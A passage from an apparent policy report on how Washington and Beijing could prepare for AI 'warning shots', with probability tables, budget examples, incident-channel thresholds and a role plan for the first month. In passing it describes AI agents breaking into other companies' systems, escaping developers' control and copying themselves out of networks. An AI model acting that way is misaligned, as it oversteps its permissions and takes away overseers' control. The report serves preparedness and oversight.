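| Only suspected | 25–45% | 1–4% | 5–15% | 1–4% |

Talks are a little more likely after a public American breakthrough than after a Chinese one because Beijing has a standing request for cooperation. Washington would be more inclined to catch up before talking if it fell behind.

### What would change the estimates

After a public demonstration, forecasters should first look for an independent test. If outsiders can't reproduce what the Chinese laboratory claims, the forecast should move most of the way to the "only suspected" row. If they can, the next question is how soon an American laboratory matches the result.

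An official accusation that the laboratory used smuggled chips or copied an American model should raise the forecast probability of export controls, perhaps by 5 to 10 percentage points. Although the accusation makes the rival look less able, it identifies a problem for which Washington already has a remedy. A meeting between Trump and Xi scheduled for the following month would lower the probability by about 10 points, at least until the meeting was over.

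The strongest warning sign of sabotage would be officials starting to talk about a deadline. If several of them say that the lead will become permanent within months, the odds of a threat or sabotage should roughly double, to a probability of about 8 to 27 per cent after an intelligence discovery. New air defences around data centres would also suggest a higher risk, but they would probably appear late. Credible evidence that American models are level with the rival's would bring the odds back down.

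If the leading state offers to let its rival's specialists test the new system, the chance of a joint step might rise by 15 percentage points. The increase should be much smaller if the offer comes with a demand to freeze everyone's AI at its present level, because the rival will suspect that the freeze is the real purpose of the offer.

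## Using the forecasts to prepare

A government can't train investigators or negotiate an alert system within days of learning about a rival's breakthrough. It has to pay for such preparations earlier, without knowing which event will come or whether any will. Forecasts can help it choose which preparations to pay for.

### What a preparation is worth

> value = chance of the event × gain in the chance of a good response × stakes − cost

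The team first has to write down what counts as a good response, for example a joint step within 180 days and no attack on the wrong party. The stakes are how much better things would turn out after a good response than after a bad one.

The forecast for each event is useful mainly for estimating how much a measure would improve the chance of a good response. Suppose a measure doubles the odds of one. If the chance was 3 per cent without the measure, it rises to about 6. If it was 40 per cent, it rises to 57, and if it was 90, it rises to 95. The same work therefore adds most when the outcome is still uncertain. A written limit with a 3 per cent chance would have to be about six times as valuable as a joint step with a 40 per cent chance to deserve equal effort. It could be, but that needs to be argued for.

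In this invented example, a government has $80 million, enough to fund only one of two proposals. The first would pay for investigators who can read AI logs, establish who ran a system and check whether a claimed breakthrough is real. The second would pay for a plan, worked out with a rival country, to shut down AI agents that are loose on both countries' networks.

| Event within two years | Chance | Stakes | Investigators: gain | Value | Shutdown plan: gain | Value |
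|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 10% | $50bn | 2 points | $100m | 5 points | $250m |
| AI-enabled attack | 20% | $20bn | 3 points | $120m | None | $0 |
| Rival's breakthrough | 15% | $40bn | 1 point | $60m | None | $0 |
| Total, less the cost | | | | $200m | | $170m |

The investigators win narrowly, because they are some use in all three events. But the shutdown plan wins if the chance of a loss-of-control incident is above 12 per cent. At 20 per cent it is worth $420 million against $300 million for the investigators, and at 5 per cent only $45 million against $150 million. Officials who disagree about the budget can therefore stop arguing about AI in general and argue about whether one probability is above or below 12 per cent. (Both proposals are worth more than they cost, so the government could also look for another $80 million.)

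If officials can't agree even on that, they can look for measures that would work across many possible futures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends testing a plan against hundreds of scenarios to find the ones where it fails. This approach favours measures like the investigators. The paper also explains that governments and companies buy too few of these measures because whoever pays for readiness bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.

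### Finding out what happened

Detection comes first, because the incident channel depends on it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine an American company whose AI speeds up the company's research until nobody can control the system. Some employees think it threatens national security but don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Wasil and colleagues propose fairly ordinary remedies. Officials would regularly interview staff at the leading developers, and at least one government hotline would have operators who can recognise an AI emergency. Auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do in nuclear safety. A special unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers in an emergency.

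Wasil and colleagues used invented scenarios, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. That break-in makes the inspectors look more useful, because OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until six days after the attack ended. Companies tend to have the best evidence of a dangerous fault and the most to lose from publishing it, so a reporting system that depends on their goodwill could fail in the cases that matter most.

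Better detection improves attribution, but only for the government that has the evidence. If American investigators alone conclude that a blackout in Chinese cities was an accident, Beijing has little reason to believe them. A joint fact-finding procedure would help, and it could also lead officials to see the event as a shared danger rather than a sign of a rival's strength.

The two governments could agree now on a list of specialists from each side, the logs that companies must keep, and the exchange of a digital fingerprint of those logs on the first day of an incident. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the logs. Specialists from both countries would then read the same copy. The governments could usually withhold the model's weights and training methods, which investigators seldom need to establish who gave an order.

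Governments would also save time in an emergency if they already shared a vocabulary for AI incidents. Mengesha points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard classes of nuclear incident, so governments don't have to argue about what the words mean. AI incidents will be harder to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's network but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

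The specialists could practise on the Hugging Face attack, because outside investigators have already published an account of it. Experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to make the next round of the AI dialogue a success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit".

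### Thresholds for the incident channel

Washington and Beijing haven't said publicly which incidents their channel is for. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes passages from the two governments' September texts, but none of them contains a threshold. Three specialists made suggestions to VOA that would set different thresholds.

Paul Triolo's trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in the United States or China, would catch near misses. Read literally, it would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face, in which one American company's agents broke into another's systems, so Washington would have had to report a domestic embarrassment to Beijing. It would not have covered the Australian health portal incident, because the portal is in neither country. The two governments may prefer to cover only cases in which an agent from one country accesses systems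 in the other.

Kyle Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm would produce few messages, each worth a minister's attention, but the agents might have been loose for weeks before a message was sent.

Melanie Sisson, who treats research accidents and deliberate attacks separately, also suggests that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

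Lowering the threshold for sending a message catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. Suppose that 100 incidents a year come near the threshold and two are real emergencies. If a low threshold catches 90 per cent of the emergencies but also triggers a message for 10 per cent of the other incidents, only about one message in six will be about a real emergency. If a high threshold catches 60 per cent and triggers a message for 1 per cent of the others, more than half the messages will be about real emergencies, but two emergencies in five will be missed.

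The governments can reduce this problem by sending different messages to different people. The three proposals then fit together as levels. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Level | What sets it off | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters computers in the other country without permission | Technical staff | One day |
| 2 | AI causes serious physical or economic harm, by accident or attack | The officials who lead the dialogue | Three hours |
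| 3 | An incident affects nuclear command or similar infrastructure | Both presidents | At once |

Triolo also thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

The staff also need a second route, because Beijing has suspended a hotline before. The two militaries might provide one. At its first meeting in November, their working group discussed more channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information promptly, according to UA.News.

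Agreed thresholds mainly improve readiness. They may also make warnings slightly more credible, since a warning that the rules require looks less like a trick.

### Drafts in several sizes

Nobody can tell beforehand how much agreement an event will make possible, so officials should have drafts of varying scope. The smallest might be a one-page statement that names the danger. A second could commit both sides to help each other contain escaped AI agents, and a third could put the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into writing. The largest would limit the training or release of dangerous models and include a way to verify compliance. Given the forecasts, officials will probably use the smaller drafts more often, but the largest takes the longest to write.

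Each draft should be usable even if the others are not adopted. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the alert system he proposed to Chinese officials in September. In November he said that the understanding on human control had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Keeping the issues separate protects a small measure from larger disputes. But it also leaves out what Beijing most wants, so a limit on training may need a companion text about chips.

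Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without a clear list of decisions that humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". A draft on military AI should therefore include worked cases. One could address whether a commander who approves an operation has also approved each of the 3,000 targets that software picks during it.

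Mengesha proposes a more ambitious form of preparation, a registry of responses. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to shut down a data centre. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could lose a bond.

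Nobody has tried this for AI, and no authority could run it for both Washington and Beijing. They could still exchange summaries. Neither would want to reveal which provocations it would leave unanswered, but complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they were uncertain where the catastrophe would begin, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

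### The first 72 hours, week and month

A plan for the first month needs to name the people responsible and a deputy for each. The 72 hours in the plan below are a working deadline, but there is no good evidence that public opinion is fixed by then.

| Role | First 72 hours | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead, a deputy national security adviser | Keeps facts and guesses in separate lists, and approves steps that make sense whoever is responsible | Picks the draft that fits the evidence | Reports to the legislature and ends emergency measures |
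| Technical lead, from the AI testing agency | Asks developers whether the system is theirs, and secures the logs | Gives an outside party access to the logs | Publishes the findings, if possible with the rival's specialists |
| Channel officer | Sends a first message, even if the cause is unknown | Proposes joint containment or a joint reading of the logs | Prepares a meeting |
| Spokesperson, a cabinet member | Says what officials don't know, and avoids both "attack" and "accident" | Corrects the first account | Explains whether other models share the fault |
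| Challenger, from outside the team | Argues against the favourite explanation | Looks for evidence that would overturn it | Lists what the team got wrong |

The incident lead and the technical lead protect attribution, while the spokesperson and the challenger affect the message. The channel officer depends on readiness, because the officer can do little without someone to call.

Wasil and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which triggers would activate an emergency plan and which agency is responsible for what, then holding regular drills. A useful drill would include a planned mistake for the team to correct. In one version of the imagined blackout, the spokesperson calls it an attack on live television before the technical lead learns that the agents came from an American laboratory, so the team has to practise retracting the claim.

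### Making bad responses less likely

A simple rule could prevent mistaken reprisals more easily than any other bad response. Before any armed action or sabotage, two agencies working separately should confirm who ran the AI system and whether they meant the harm. A late review of this kind stopped American forces from boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, after a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The rule shouldn't delay defence, so technicians could still isolate infected data centres at once.

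Governments should also protect the weights of powerful models before anyone can steal them. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond. It could also provoke a reprisal against the wrong country, because a stolen American model might do damage in China while its developer truthfully denies involvement.

A crash programme is harder to prevent, because after the blackout somebody will say that only stronger AI could have stopped the agents. Officials can prepare a list of defences that don't require a stronger model, such as replacing obsolete software and keeping manual controls for power grids. Emergency funding and waivers of safety rules could expire after 90 days unless the legislature renews them.

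Analysts should also be ready to produce an independent estimate of the rival's lead within two weeks of an event, and to revise it publicly. American politicians warned for years of a missile gap that turned out to favour the United States. Such an estimate helps officials draw better conclusions from the event, though a bad one could mislead them.

If hospitals and banks can't work without a particular AI system, ministers may be tempted to patch the fault and play down the danger, because switching the system off would do more immediate damage. Backups make it easier to respond honestly, because a shutdown would then be less disruptive.

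### Objections to relying on warning shots

People who expect a disaster to change everyone's mind may put off work they could do now. The disaster may never come in a recognisable form, or may come too late. Even a clear one could have little effect on people who don't understand what it means. Some campaigners against frontier AI therefore argue, probably rightly, that most of the persuasion has to happen beforehand.

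Mengesha accepts that prevention comes first where human extinction is possible, but adds that even 99 per cent reliability would not contain every failure. A reasonable test for any preparation is whether it would be useful if no disaster ever happened. Inspectors and good logs meet that test, but a publicity campaign held back until people have died does not. Even preparations that pass can take time away from prevention, because the same few specialists often do both jobs. When a team calculates the value of a preparation, it should subtract the value of the prevention work those people would otherwise have done.

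Mengesha notes that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. If an official calls every escaped agent a warning shot, ministers will have lost interest by the time one reaches a hospital. Waiting for an undeniable case is no safer, since that case may be enormous. Officials can call minor events "incidents" and publish a record of their past warnings, including the wrong ones.

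Others can also use a plan for their own purposes. Powers to seize a company's logs after an accident could help a government spy on its critics, and a rival could use the incident channel to learn what the other side's models can do. Officials can use an emergency to advance a project they already had, as some did after the 11 September attacks. Drafters should therefore imagine the worst person likely to hold each power, then limit how long it lasts and what it covers. If a measure raises the chance of a good response by 5 percentage points but has a 2-point chance of turning a good response into a bad one, its net gain is 3 points.

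Forecasts of racing raise a similar worry, because they can help cause racing. In the payoff game, suppose restraint is the better choice only if a government is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Both governments are 70 per cent sure, so both hold back. Then a newspaper prints a leaked forecast that racing is likely, each government's confidence falls to 60 per cent, and both race. The forecaster gets a good Brier score even though the forecast helped cause the race.

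Keeping forecasts secret only partly solves the problem, because secrets leak and a leaked forecast looks like a plan. It would help to publish the conditions along with the number. "An 80 per cent chance of new export controls" sounds like a threat, but adding that the chance falls to 65 per cent if Beijing hands over the logs shows Beijing how to make the controls less likely. The exception is estimates of sabotage, which a government has good reason to keep among a few people.

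No one should try to cause an alarming event, whether by staging an incident, leaving a known fault in place in the hope that it will frighten people, or inflating a small failure into a large one. The harm would be certain, while the estimated chance of a written limit reaches only about one in five even in the most favourable cases, and the estimated chance of new export controls is usually at least even. If the truth came out, it would discredit everyone who had given an honest warning. The value calculation doesn't justify causing an event either, because it compares a good response to a disaster with a bad one, and both are worse than having no disaster.

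### A forecast sheet for a government team

A team can keep its forecasts on one page, with one person responsible for each entry. Every entry needs a decision that depends on it and a trigger for reviewing it. When a figure changes, the person responsible should record the old figure and the reason for the change, so that the team doesn't later misremember its earlier forecast as correct.

The sheet below is for an American team in early December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January. UDN reports that the two sides had agreed to hold the second session of the AI dialogue in the fourth quarter, so 31 December is a sensible date to check whether it took place. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the calmer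 relationship. The ranges come from the estimates for each event, and the figure for Beijing's reply is a guess.

| Entry | Figure | Decision it guides | Revise when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each of the three events within two years | The team's own | How to divide the budget | A new kind of incident occurs, or an independent test reveals a new ability |
| American agents black out Chinese cities: joint step | 60–80% | How many people staff the channel | The channel carries a test message, or either side suspends the dialogue |
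| Same event: written limit | 7–22% | How much time lawyers spend on limits | Both governments publish the Shenzhen understanding, or one disowns it |
| Cyberattack on the American grid, attacker unknown after a month: joint step | 15–30% | How much to spend on joint fact-finding | Both sides name specialists to read logs |
| Criminals attack the American grid with a Chinese open-weight model: new export control | 60–75% | Whether to warn Beijing before issuing a rule | The truce lapses, or Congress advances a chip bill |
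| Spies discover a Chinese breakthrough: threat or sabotage | 4–16% | How strict the review before an attack must be | Officials begin to name a deadline, or an American laboratory catches up |
| Beijing answers a first message within a day | 50% | Whether to use the military route at the same time | A drill or a real message tests it |
| Second session of the AI dialogue | Unconfirmed | Which small drafts to offer next | Either government confirms a session, or 31 December passes without one |
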